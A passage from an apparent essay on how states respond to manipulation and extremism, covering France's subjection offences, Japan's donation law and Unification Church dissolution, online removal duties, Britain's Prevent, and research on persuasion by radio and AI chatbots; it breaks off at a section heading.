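For both subjection offences, the maximum penalty rises to five years in prison and a €750,000 fine if the victim is a child or visibly vulnerable, if the accused leads a group that produces subjection, or if the accused acted online. It rises to seven years and €1 million if two of these conditions apply, or if members of such a group acted as an organised gang. The medical offences don't apply if the circumstances show that the patient made a free and informed decision, unless someone was keeping the patient in subjection.

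Supporters of the change, including victims' associations, argued that the old wording missed the most common kind of harm, in which a member's health collapses under years of pressure without any single act that a prosecutor can point to. Opponents replied that "techniques able to alter judgement" would cover a silent retreat, a weight-loss programme and a good deal of advertising. The phrase is broad, but the offence also requires serious damage, and the European Union's ban on manipulative AI similarly requires both a technique and a harm. Even so, a believer and her children are likely to disagree about whether giving her house to a religious community was "gravely harmful", and a judge may have to decide.

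The medical offences met more resistance. The Council of State, which advises the government on draft laws, had found that neither their necessity nor their proportionality was established. Members of parliament took the law to the Constitutional Council, which on 7 May 2024 left the new offences in place and struck down only Article 2, part of the chapter on the anti-cult mission. The law also lets a court ask listed government services for written information in subjection cases. The service may not comment on what the accused did, and the defence may contest what it supplies. These limits are sensible, given how badly American courts had fared with expert witnesses on the subject.

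### Japan: the donations law

In Japan the argument was mostly about money. The Unification Church, now officially the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification, became a religious corporation there in 1964. By the late 1980s the press was reporting on "spiritual sales", in which members sold seals, vases and other goods to people worried about their dead ancestors. Lawyers for the buyers formed a national network in 1987. The network, which advocates for the victims, counted about ¥123.7 billion in reported losses from 1987 to 2021. In 1994 courts began to hold the church liable for what its members had done.

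The case history in the Tokyo High Court's March 2026 decision shows how long milder measures had been available. In February 2009 police searched the offices of a company whose staff stopped people in the street to sell them seals, and the press linked the company to the church. The church responded with what it called compliance declarations, in which it told its leaders not to link donations to ancestral karma, not to take more than a member could afford, and to say openly that the money was for the church. The president resigned that July, and in November a court convicted two members of intimidating the company's customers. The president had returned to the post by the end of 2012.

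On 8 July 2022 a gunman killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. He reportedly told police that his mother had bankrupted the family with donations to the church, and that he thought Abe was close to it. The press put her donations at ¥100 million or more. In December 2022 parliament passed a law on the solicitation of donations, which covers every organisation and not only religious ones. It forbids solicitors to do any of the following:

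- refuse to leave when asked, or stop the donor from leaving;
- take someone to a place that is hard to leave without saying that the purpose is a donation;
- use threats to stop the donor from consulting others;
- exploit romantic feelings;
- claim special insight that a disaster will follow unless the person gives;
- ask anyone to borrow, or to sell a home, in order to give.

A donor distressed by such conduct can cancel the gift, and dependants can sometimes claim part of it back. An organisation that defies an official order under the law faces criminal penalties.

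This law looks like a model of how to target acts. A witness could describe every act it forbids, and none depends on what the religion teaches, except perhaps the claim about disaster. But the victims' lawyers thought it too weak, because a committed believer is happy to hand over her savings and may want the money back only years later. Their objection is a return to the theory of coercive persuasion, and it is probably the best reason to think that a law based on visible pressure will miss the worst cases.

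### The dissolution of the Unification Church

Japan's Religious Corporations Act lets a court dissolve a religious corporation that has broken laws and regulations and, in doing so, clearly done substantial harm to public welfare. Japanese courts had used this power after serious crimes, most famously against Aum Shinrikyo, but the Unification Church's record consisted mainly of civil wrongs. In October 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told parliament that civil wrongs did not count as breaking the law under the Act, then reversed himself the next day. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Decision concerning whether an act that constitutes a tort under Article 709* (2025) confirmed that they do count.

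Japan's education ministry sought the dissolution of the Unification Church in October 2023, and Tokyo District Court ordered it in March 2025. The order took effect as soon as the High Court upheld it on 4 March 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Upholds Unification Church Dissolution Order* (2026). The Supreme Court made the order final on 22 June. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* reported that this was the first time the Supreme Court had finalised a dissolution for civil wrongs.

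On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court concluded that the church's members had solicited donations unlawfully from 1973 to 2022 and caused a great many people very large losses. The court blamed the church for setting numerical targets that members could not meet through any socially acceptable solicitation. The targets stemmed from the founder's policy that Japanese believers should support other countries even if doing so strained the believers.

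A statement by the United Church of Christ in Japan's committee on cults (2026) quotes the High Court's findings that members hid which group they belonged to, frightened people with talk of ancestral karma and left them unable to judge properly. The committee has campaigned against the Unification Church since 1986, but the Agency for Cultural Affairs' notice of 6 March 2026 gives a similar account of the ruling. The court's language is close to Singer's, but the judges applied it to the act of giving money, where there was a date, a sum and a plaintiff, and did not have to decide whether anyone's faith was real.

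The total depends on whether settlements count as proof. The ministry alleged that 1,559 people had lost about ¥20.4 billion. According to Christian Today Japan's report on the District Court order (2025), court judgments accounted for roughly a tenth of this, with 32 rulings covering 169 people and about ¥2.2 billion. The rest came from settlements, which the church argued prove nothing about who was at fault. That is true of any one settlement, but it is a less persuasive argument about a pattern over four decades, and the court judgments alone cover many people.

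Dissolution takes away the corporation's legal personality and, with it, its property. Members may still pray, meet, preach and ask for donations, and the group may continue as an unincorporated association. Members cannot be imprisoned for belonging to it, unlike members of Falun Gong in China. The Supreme Court therefore called the burden on believers indirect.

In practice the burden is heavy. Ito (2026), the court-appointed liquidator, told the court on 24 November that more than nine-tenths of the church's leases had been dealt with and that its own buildings were going on sale. Electricity suppliers had refused to renew contracts for many sites. Ito had decided to dismiss all but a few of the roughly thirty remaining employees on 10 December. Members whose church has closed may not see the burden as indirect, even if the term is legally correct.

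Donors have until 20 May 2027 to claim their money back, and 411 people had applied by late November. Ito has engaged about 400 lawyers to interview every claimant, because the church's surviving records and many donors' memories are incomplete. In Jiji Press' *Victims, Others Happy about Unification Church Dissolution Order* (2026), one supporter of the victims called the ruling "only a starting point". The lawyers see compensation as much of the purpose of dissolution. A fine would have gone to the state, and each donor would still have had to sue a wealthy church alone.

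### The religious-freedom case against dissolution

The most outspoken critics abroad write for *Bitter Winter*, a magazine that campaigns for religious minorities. Its founder, Introvigne, argues that the judges reinterpreted the law under political pressure after an assassination and gave thin reasons. The decision is only four pages long and rejects the 2022 donations law as an adequate alternative in a single clause. Duval, a lawyer who also advocates for the church's side, says that Japan dissolved a church for funding humanitarian work abroad. That misdescribes the ruling, which was based on how members raised the money and mentions aid to other countries only to explain where the fundraising targets came from.

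A stronger objection is that Japan may have dissolved the organisation in 2026 largely for what it did before 2009. Introvigne says that improper solicitation fell to nearly zero after the 2009 declarations. The church told the High Court that only two final civil judgments concerned later conduct, and that the last payment in either case was in 2014. The High Court found instead that unlawful solicitation had continued, and the Supreme Court found that the church had no effective safeguards and might well set similar donation targets again. Donors also tend to complain only after they have left, so recent years look better than they were. The strength of the objection depends on how much recent misconduct has gone unreported, which is hard to estimate.

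Scholars have raised milder doubts. Ishizaki, also in *Bitter Winter*, wants courts to read the dissolution clause narrowly, and its words "clearly" and "substantially" give that reading some support. Itoigawa (2025) reports in *Japanese court wary of future harm from Unification Church* that legal experts thought those words set a high standard, which the ministry tried to meet by proving that the wrongdoing was organised, unscrupulous and continuous.

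Fujiwara (2023), a university scholar not writing for either side, warned before the ministry applied for a dissolution order that dissolving religious bodies too easily could have a chilling effect on religion in general and drive abusive spiritual businesses underground. The chilling effect is a reasonable worry. In July 2026 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, in a notice to the prefectures (2026), asked officials as part of their ordinary work to gather what information they could about religious corporations.

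There is already some sign that the group is moving underground. Kim (2026) reported in the South Korean magazine *Sisa Journal* in August that it was still guiding Japanese members to donate, now for the release of its leader, Han Hak-ja, whom the Korean authorities had detained. The donations law still applies to an unincorporated group, but such a group, unlike a religious corporation, doesn't have to file annual accounts with the authorities.

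## The view that online platforms should be made to remove extremist material

Japan's courts took more than two and a half years to dissolve the Unification Church. Supporters of removal duties think courts are far too slow to deal with online propaganda, because copies of a video can spread within minutes, months before a court would act. They would require platforms to decide first whether to remove material, and let judges review those decisions afterwards.

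### From voluntary cooperation to a legal duty

In 2014 and 2015 the Islamic State, an armed group that then controlled much of Syria and Iraq, used ordinary social media to publish films of its murders and to recruit young Europeans. The older tools worked badly against it because European prosecutors could not reach the speakers, the platforms had no licence that a government could withdraw, and a supporter who lost one account could open another within minutes. Governments first asked the platforms for help. From 2015 EU states ran a voluntary scheme with them, and Europol, the EU's police agency, sent companies material to consider removing.

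On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the first attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched it live, and that nobody reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Over the next 24 hours the company removed or blocked 1.5 million copies.

The video of the Christchurch attack is the strongest case for a removal duty. Hardly anyone defended it, the copies were nearly identical, and no court could have ruled on 1.5 million of them. But Facebook acted without a duty to do so, while the forum Kiwi Farms refused a request from the New Zealand police for information about its users. A removal duty makes the most difference to companies that would otherwise do nothing, and many of those are small, foreign and hard to reach.

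Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Christchurch Call, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to stop people uploading terrorist content and governments promised to enforce their laws while respecting free expression. The United States, citing free speech, did not join until 2021. In a crisis, the large companies now share digital fingerprints of a video so that each can block copies. They first did this in October 2019, after an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany.

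### How the laws work

| Measure | Who decides first | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Appeal for the person who posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG (Germany, 2017 to 2024) | The platform, after a complaint | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, otherwise usually 7 days | €50 million | From 2021, a review by the platform |
| Terrorist content regulation (EU, since 2022) | A national authority | One hour from the order | 4% of worldwide turnover | The platform, the authority in its home state, a court |
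| Digital Services Act (EU, in full since 2024) | The platform, after a notice | None fixed | 6% of worldwide turnover | The platform, a dispute body, a court |
| Online Safety Act (UK, 2023) | The platform | "Swiftly" once aware | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | The platform |
| Christchurch Call (2019) | The platform | None | None | Whatever the platform offers |

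Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required networks with more than two million German users to act on complaints about content covered by about twenty existing offences, such as incitement to hatred. It created no new speech offences. When asked why companies and not courts should decide, the justice ministry replied that hosts already had to delete unlawful content once they knew of it, and that German civil law did not generally require a court ruling first. *Comparative Media Regulation in the United States and Europe* quotes the answer in full. Dempsey (2018), in *Germany Takes on the Social Media Giants*, gives a more practical reason, that complaints would have waited in long queues if they had gone to court.

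Companies could be fined for a defective complaints system, but not for a single wrong decision. The authorities had to get a court to confirm that a post was illegal before they could use a company's failure to remove it as grounds for a fine. Companies did not need a court's confirmation to take a post down.

The best-known fines were for procedural failures. Facebook was fined €2 million in 2019 for under-reporting complaints, having put its complaint form where few users found it. Telegram was fined about €5.1 million in 2022 because it had no proper way for users to complain and no address in Germany for legal papers.

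In 2024 the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) replaced almost all of NetzDG. It keeps the basic method but drops the fixed deadlines. Anyone may report illegal content to a platform, which must decide promptly and explain its decision to the person who posted it. That person has at least six months to complain to the platform, may then go to an independent dispute body, and may sue at any stage. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create and pay for a yearly independent audit. The first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and poor transparency rather than illegal posts.

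The EU kept a strict deadline for terrorist content. Albus, in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed*, describes the **terrorist content regulation** as the first EU measure to bind hosting companies on the moderation of illegal content. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), it works like this:

1. An official decides that a post incites, solicits or glorifies terrorism, or gives instructions for it, in a way that creates a danger of further offences. Journalism, research, art and "radical, polemic or controversial views" on politics are exempt.
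2. The authority checks that removal won't disrupt a police investigation. A company that has never had an order from it gets 12 hours' notice of the procedure, except in an emergency.
3. The authority sends an order with its reasons and the exact web address, and the company has one hour to block the post throughout the EU.
4. The company keeps a copy for six months in case somebody challenges the order. The authority in the company's home state can cancel an order that seriously or manifestly breaches the regulation or fundamental rights.
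5. The company or the person who posted can go to court in the state that issued the order.

Each state chooses its own authority, which need not be a court. In Ireland it is the police.

Authorities have used the power sparingly. The European Commission (2024) knew of at least 349 removal orders from six states by the end of 2023. The Dutch authority issued about 330 in 2024 and 2025, roughly a fifth of the EU total, which implies about 1,650 across the EU. Irish police issued one in 2025, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. Companies obeyed almost all the Dutch orders in time, and the authority imposed no fines.

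The Dutch figures come from an official review, WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026). It also found that the one-hour limit for companies to remove a post seldom causes the delay. Posts stay up while officials search for them by hand, assess them and consult the police. About three-quarters of the material officials flag never leads to an order, because it falls in a grey area or is already gone. Small firms find the one-hour limit hard to meet, and firms with no European office are hard to reach.

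Britain's Online Safety Act relies less on orders about particular posts and more on general duties. Platforms must assess the risk that people will use them for listed offences, including terrorism, take proportionate steps against it, and remove illegal content swiftly once they know of it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, has enforced these duties since March 2025 and can ask a court to have a service blocked. Ministers dropped a planned duty covering "legal but harmful" material for adults after objections about free speech. A platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that someone has committed an offence and no such grounds to infer a defence. This standard is far lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial, though having a post removed is also far less serious than being convicted.

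In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that a British regulator could not override the First Amendment.

### Whether firms remove too much

The main objection is to what is usually called "new-school speech regulation", a term Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, introduced in 2014. The state puts pressure on a company that speakers depend on, and the company silences them. Old-school regulation threatens the speaker directly with prison, a fine or an injunction.

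The main worry is that platforms would have an incentive to delete lawful posts. A single post earns a platform a tiny fraction of a cent. Leaving up an illegal post may contribute to a large fine, while deleting a lawful one loses the platform almost no money, because its author will probably complain but keep using the platform. A company that cares about money should therefore delete any post it is unsure about. The author of a deleted post never faces an accuser or a judge, whereas Charles Schenck got a trial.

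This has happened. In the first days of 2018, just after NetzDG took full effect, Twitter removed an anti-Muslim post by Beatrix von Storch, a leading AfD politician. It then blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* for mocking her. In 2017, before any of these laws took full effect but while governments were pressing hard for action, an automated system at YouTube took down thousands of videos in which Syrians had documented their own war.

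In June 2020 France's Constitutional Council largely accepted the objection. It struck down a law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove hate speech and one hour to obey a police order about terrorist content. The judges said the 24-hour rule encouraged companies to delete posts even when they were not manifestly illegal. The one-hour rule left no time to get a court's ruling before complying, and a single failure to comply could bring a year in prison. Two years later the Council upheld the French law that applies the EU's one-hour rule, under which a judge can review an order within days. The one-hour deadline alone therefore did not make a law unconstitutional, and fast access to a court was a major reason the Council upheld the second law.

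Supporters reply that companies have less incentive to remove too much than it seems, since regulators mostly fine them for bad systems, not single mistakes. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27 per cent of the posts that people reported under NetzDG, and Twitter about 11 per cent. Companies that deleted whenever in doubt would have removed far more. A legal assessment for the German justice ministry in 2020 found no systematic over-removal but recommended stronger rights for users to object, and parliament added a right to a review the next year. WODC also found no sign of systematic over-removal in the Netherlands.

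That is decent evidence against the crudest version of the objection, but it covers only part of what platforms take down. Companies usually check a reported post against their own rules first, and if it breaks them, they remove it without deciding whether it was legal. The Dutch evaluation drew on documents, workshops and 28 interviews, and nobody had appealed against an order, so no judge had examined one. The lack of appeals could mean that the orders were sound, or that people who post such material don't contact the authorities.

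The EU tries to limit the removal of lawful posts through transparency reports, appeals and audits. The reports count removals, which can show a sudden change but not how many of the posts were lawful. Appeals are more informative because someone reviews the individual post again, but they depend on the author knowing what happened and caring enough to object. In July 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook could not delete posts under its own hate speech rules without telling the user and hearing their side. Auditors could check a random sample of removals, which would come closest to showing how many were lawful, but the company chooses and pays them.

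Errors may also fall unevenly. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reported in January 2026, based on research and expert interviews, that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. Even with a low overall error rate, an Arabic-language news site could repeatedly lose its videos.

The one-hour order is probably the easiest of these measures to defend, because it names a post and gives reasons, and a court can cancel it. An informal referral, in which an official points out a post and the company decides under its own rules, lacks these safeguards. Many EU states send referrals first and order removal only if the company does nothing. The Netherlands uses orders alone, and its evaluators suggested considering referrals because they are quicker. Opponents there argued, much as Balkin does,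 that referrals would leave the real decision to private companies.

Balkin himself supports some regulation of platforms. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that social media companies will inevitably moderate content, and that governments should keep payment systems and basic internet services from doing so because they are bad at it. He accepts private rules that are stricter than the law, provided that many companies apply different ones. He worries about a few dominant platforms, much as regulators once worried about NBC and CBS.

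Other governments copied Germany's NetzDG law without the same court oversight. Whether removing material reduces extremism is a separate question. Even supporters of removal accept that taking down a video does not help a teenager who has already watched it.

### Britain's Prevent programme

Prevent tries to reach that teenager. It has existed in some form since 2003, and since 2015 British schools, universities, health services, councils, police and prisons have had a legal duty to help stop people from being drawn into terrorism. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes how a referral works. A worried teacher or doctor checks with the colleague responsible for safeguarding and, if still concerned, sends a form to the police. Specialist officers assess the person's susceptibility and risk, and may pass the case to Channel, a panel that the local council chairs and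 that usually includes health and social workers. The panel can offer mentoring, religious guidance or help with education and work.

A referral doesn't create a criminal record, and the person, or a parent if the person is under 18, must consent to any support. If consent is refused, the police manage any risk they think remains.

Referrals reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, up 39 per cent. Children aged 11 to 15 were the largest group, and 393 referrals concerned children of ten or under. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports that 56 per cent of cases involved no identified ideology, 20 per cent concerned the extreme right and 8 per cent Islamist extremism. Channel panels adopted 1,810 cases, or 18 per cent, up from 11 per cent the year before. The share is lower over the longer run, at about one in twelve. The Home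 Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026) reports that since 2015 officers have assessed more than 66,000 referrals and about 5,700 people have accepted help.

Teachers have much the same lopsided incentive as platforms, because nobody will blame them for an unnecessary referral but they may never forgive themselves for missing a killer. A researcher told UK MPs that teachers were "frightened of missing anything" and that panels had usually taken on only 7 to 9 per cent of referrals from education. England's Children's Commissioner found that officials closed 79 per cent of the 4,715 referrals of children in the year to March 2025 without taking them further.

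Defenders say that this is how screening works, and that a closed case does the child little harm. The harm depends partly on what happens to the records. In 2020 the High Court ruled that London's police had unlawfully kept data about a boy whose school had referred him at the age of 11.

The other persistent complaint is that Prevent targets opinions. For years it officially defined extremism as opposition to "fundamental British values", which covers many lawful beliefs. In 2019 the Court of Appeal found government guidance to universities on extremist speakers unlawful because it did not give proper weight to free speech. Universities remain under pressure. Times Higher Education's *Rise in right-wing extremism drives up counter-terror referrals* (2026) reports that formal referrals from universities rose by almost half in a year and that more universities had cancelled events over extremist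 views.

The most serious failures have been cases where Prevent did not stop people who went on to kill. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024, had been referred to Prevent three times. Officials closed the case each time because they saw no clear evidence of an extremist ideology. The man who killed the MP David Amess in 2021 had been through Channel, Prevent's support programme, years earlier. Lord Anderson, then the interim commissioner overseeing Prevent, reviewed both cases for the government. In April 2026 the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the referral system was unprepared for modern extremism, according to a UK Parliament page.

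The most careful assessment of Prevent is the National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026). The auditors found evidence that the programme helps the people it supports, but also found that it is "inherently difficult to prove" that it reduces terrorism. They warned that the growing number of borderline cases raises the risk that councils will decide similar cases differently. Prevent Watch, a group that campaigns against the programme, published a statement titled *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026). The title omits the evidence that Prevent helps the people it supports, though the auditors did not show that any of them would otherwise have turned to violence. The auditors also saw little justification for the Home Office's underspending on Prevent, and *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils* (Merrick, 2026) reports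 that the councils' share of the money has halved.

In October 2026 an education official, Kate Dixon, told the public inquiry into the Southport murders that the present system was "not working" for schools. *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss* (Lucas, 2026) reports a call for a wider system that would also deal with extreme violence. Such a system would depend less on what a child believes, which civil libertarians should welcome. But it would also bring in many more children who would never hurt anyone, as is already true of most children teachers refer.

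## How much mass persuasion changes what people do

All five views of what a state may do rest on an assumption about how strongly persuasion works. Brandeis trusted audiences to judge well once they had heard a reply, and Loewenstein did not. James Lawrence Fly called radio the most potent of all instruments in 1941, when hardly anyone had tried to measure how many votes it changed. Researchers have since run large experiments on AI chatbots, and economists have estimated how many votes several broadcasters changed. Those broadcasts mostly swayed a few voters in a hundred, which is less than the people who feared them believed, but sometimes enough to matter.

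### How the radio studies work

Comparing radio listeners with non-listeners reveals little about radio's effect, because the two groups already differ in other ways. A German family with a radio in 1932 was probably richer and more urban than a family without one, and might have voted differently anyway. Economists therefore compare places with stronger and weaker radio signals instead of people, because listeners do not choose the signal's strength.

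To estimate how broadcasts affected behavior, researchers start with the position, height and power of each transmitter, then use broadcasting engineers' software to predict how well the signal reached each village or district. Two villages may be equally far from a transmitter and at the same altitude, but a hill blocks the signal to one of them. The hill was there long before the political events being studied, so if the two villages later behave differently, the broadcasts are the likely reason. As a check, researchers look for effects where there shouldn't be any, such as on elections held before the station went on the air.

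This method misses any effect that reached both kinds of place, such as the effect of a speech that newspapers reprinted all over the country. It also can't show which people in a district changed their minds.

### German radio against the Nazis, then for them

Germany between the wars is an unusually good case for measuring the effect of persuasion because the political slant of radio broadcasts changed while the transmitters stayed in the same places. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) divides the period into three. Until 1929, German radio avoided party politics. Weimar governments then used it to broadcast news and speeches that favoured them, and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, his government controlled the stations. Nazi politicians had appeared on the radio four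 times in ten years, but they appeared 28 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

In 1928, when radio was apolitical, reception made no difference to the Nazi vote. In September 1930, when broadcasts opposed the Nazis, their vote grew more slowly in districts with better reception. By March 1933, five weeks of Nazi broadcasting had reversed the effect of nearly four years of broadcasting against them, and their vote grew faster in districts with better reception. The researchers estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2, not far behind the leading Social Democrats' 24.5. In 1933 they would have won 41.0 per cent instead of 43.9.

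Germany is too flat for hills alone to produce enough variation in reception, so Adena and colleagues also relied on distance from the transmitters. Distance is less random than terrain because broadcasters built transmitters near large cities. They adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, earlier voting and many other factors. They also tested radio against 156 results that it could not have influenced, and found about as many apparent effects as chance would produce. Most reassuringly, the effect changes direction in 1933 even when the signal is held constant, so new transmitters can't explain the reversal.

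The 1930 result is harder to use in an argument about policy because the government started broadcasting in its own favour and shut the Nazis out at about the same time. The 4.1 points could therefore come from rebuttal, exclusion or both. Adena and colleagues conclude that restricting extremist speech helps the media protect a democracy, but a civil libertarian could read the same figure as evidence for rebutting such speech.

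### What 2.9 points meant in votes

The estimate for 1933 uses the share of households predicted to subscribe to radio given the strength of the signal, which was about 22.8% in the average district. Each additional percentage point of subscribers added about 0.128 percentage points to the Nazis' gain in vote share since the previous election, so radio added about 2.9 points in total (22.8 × 0.128). Germans cast about 39.3 million valid votes, which makes this about 1.1 million votes. The Nazis won 17.3 million votes, and on this estimate would have won about 16.1 million without radio.

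The Nazis and their nationalist allies, the DNVP, together took 51.9 per cent of the vote. If the 1.1 million had voted for other parties, the government would have had 49.0 per cent and no majority. Even if radio gave Hitler this majority, it mattered less than it seems, because his government had arrested the Communist leaders and kept the party's deputies out of parliament, which would have left it with a majority of the remaining seats anyway. The law that then let Hitler rule by decree needed a two-thirds majority, which he reached with the votes of the Catholic Centre Party.

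The figure could be too high, because some of the Nazi gain in districts with good reception may reflect only the end of hostile broadcasts that had held the Nazi vote down there. It could also be too low, because the calculation seems to give a small rural district as much weight as a large city, and people in cities listened more.

Another way to express the result is the persuasion rate, the share of an audience that changes its behaviour because of the message. Adena and colleagues estimate it at 36.8 per cent for the 1930 message against voting for extremists and 9.8 per cent for the 1933 Nazi message, assuming four voters listened per subscription. The Nazis had less time and aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. It is also easier to put people off a party than to win them over to one, since a discouraged voter can stay at home.

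### Where propaganda backfired

Elections no longer measured support for the Nazis once Germany was a dictatorship, so Adena and colleagues used other evidence. They counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and the Jews deported from each city before deportation became systematic, when it depended largely on denunciations by neighbours. A one-standard-deviation increase in radio signal strength, a typical difference between cities, was associated with 21 per cent more deportations and 22 per cent more letters. Signal strength had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials organised.

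Radio had roughly three times its average effect in German cities that had murdered or expelled their Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In cities where a Jewish community had lived through those years without a pogrom, the same increase in signal went with 28 per cent fewer deportations and 45 per cent fewer letters. The researchers attribute this to listeners who knew the broadcasts were false and came to think worse of the regime. If radio had only signalled that violence would go unpunished, it should not have reduced violence anywhere, so some of its effect was probably persuasion.

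A medieval pogrom is a distant indicator of what people believed in 1937. The far-right vote in 1924 is better evidence, and it also predicts where the propaganda worked best. It confirms that propaganda had the most effect on people who already partly agreed, but it does not show that propaganda backfired. The claim that propaganda can make people kinder to its targets therefore depends almost entirely on the medieval comparison.

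### RTLM and the killings in Rwanda

Rwanda suits the method much better than Germany because it is hilly almost everywhere. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) studied RTLM, the radio station that urged Hutu to kill their Tutsi neighbours. He compared villages within the same commune, a local administrative area, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hill happened to block the signal. He measured violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages.

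In Rwanda, participation in the violence was 12 to 13 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in coverage by a radio station that called for genocide. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants nationwide to the station, a tenth of the total. Another station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect, so radio reception alone can't explain the pattern.

Much of RTLM's influence reached people beyond the range of its signal. About 6,000 militia members took part because their own village could hear the station, and about 16,000 because neighbouring villages could. Together they make up more than a quarter of the 77,000 people prosecuted for organised violence. The broadcasts account for only about 7 per cent of the 432,000 prosecuted as individuals. The station seems to have worked mainly by mobilising local organisers, who then recruited others in person.

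These are counts of people prosecuted, not deaths, and some local courts may have been more willing to prosecute than others. Nobody recorded who was listening, and only about a third of households owned a radio.

Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed convicted perpetrators, argued in 2007 that accounts of the genocide had greatly exaggerated RTLM's role. He pointed out that the signal didn't cover the whole country, that the killing didn't start earliest where reception was best, and that some of the most violent broadcasts came after most of the killing. Perpetrators mostly described face-to-face pressure from other men. Straus thought radio mattered, but only "when situated in a broader context of violence". In 2011 Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a blog post about an early version of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, found this plausible and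 noted that comparing villages can't disprove it.

That seems right, and the two accounts have much in common. Both say that most of the violence would have happened without the station, and both give local organisers a central role. The comparison of villages shows what reception added in a country where the army and militias were already killing, but it can't show what the same words would have done in peacetime, or whether the nine months of preparation mattered more than the instructions that followed. RTLM also told its listeners that the new government would not punish killers and would treat Hutu who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. This was as much a threat as an argument, and only a station with state backing could have made it credible.

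### Father Coughlin and Hitler's speeches

Father Coughlin, the American radio priest whom officials silenced in 1942, had no government behind him. He supported Roosevelt in 1932 but campaigned against him in 1936. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) compared counties whose reception of Coughlin's broadcasts differed because of the terrain. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure cut Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about 2.4 percentage points. Counties with more exposure were also more likely to have a branch of the pro-Nazi German-American Bund, and they bought fewer war bonds during World War II.

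Roosevelt still won nearly 61 per cent of the vote and all but two states. Coughlin had helped found a new party for the election, but its candidate won less than 2 per cent. As in Germany, it was apparently easier to turn listeners against one politician than to win them over to another. The effects on Bund branches and war bonds are more worrying than the effect on the vote, because they suggest that a weekly programme could still affect what people did several years later.

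Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, found that Hitler's rallies had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote over five national elections, though the rallies look like an even stronger candidate for a large effect. Using data on his public speeches from 1927 to 1933, they compared the change in the Nazi vote in places he visited with the change in similar places he did not. The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, after a very short and one-sided campaign.

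Many of the people who came to hear Hitler probably supported him already, whereas radio also reached people who had bought a set for music and sport. Newspapers reported the rallies beyond the towns that held them, so the comparison may miss part of the rallies' effect. The finding still counts against the common idea that Hitler's speeches persuaded Germany to accept dictatorship. It also fits the radio results fairly well, since in both cases persuasion had the most effect when the other side had little chance to reply.

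### Experiments with chatbots

Researchers who study chatbots can decide at random who talks to a persuasive one. In a typical experiment, a participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats for several minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rates it again. A comparison group has no such conversation. The difference between the groups reliably measures the conversation's effect, at least for those people on that day. However, a one-point difference on this scale is a change in stated agreement, not a percentage point of the vote.

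The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The average persuasive conversation lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model.

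Opinions of candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 US election. A conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of a hundred, according to PsyPost's report on the study, *AI can change political opinions*. Campaign video advertisements usually have a considerably smaller effect. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the effects were larger, at around ten points among voters who had opposed the candidate.

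Much of this persuasion fades. In the British study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month.

Chatbots can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested frontier models on 14,779 British adults, who were asked to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses or give money to the organisations behind them. The conversations had sizable effects on these actions. Signing a petition is easier than voting, but it is a better test of whether people will act than rating their views on a slider.

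### Chatbots against human persuaders

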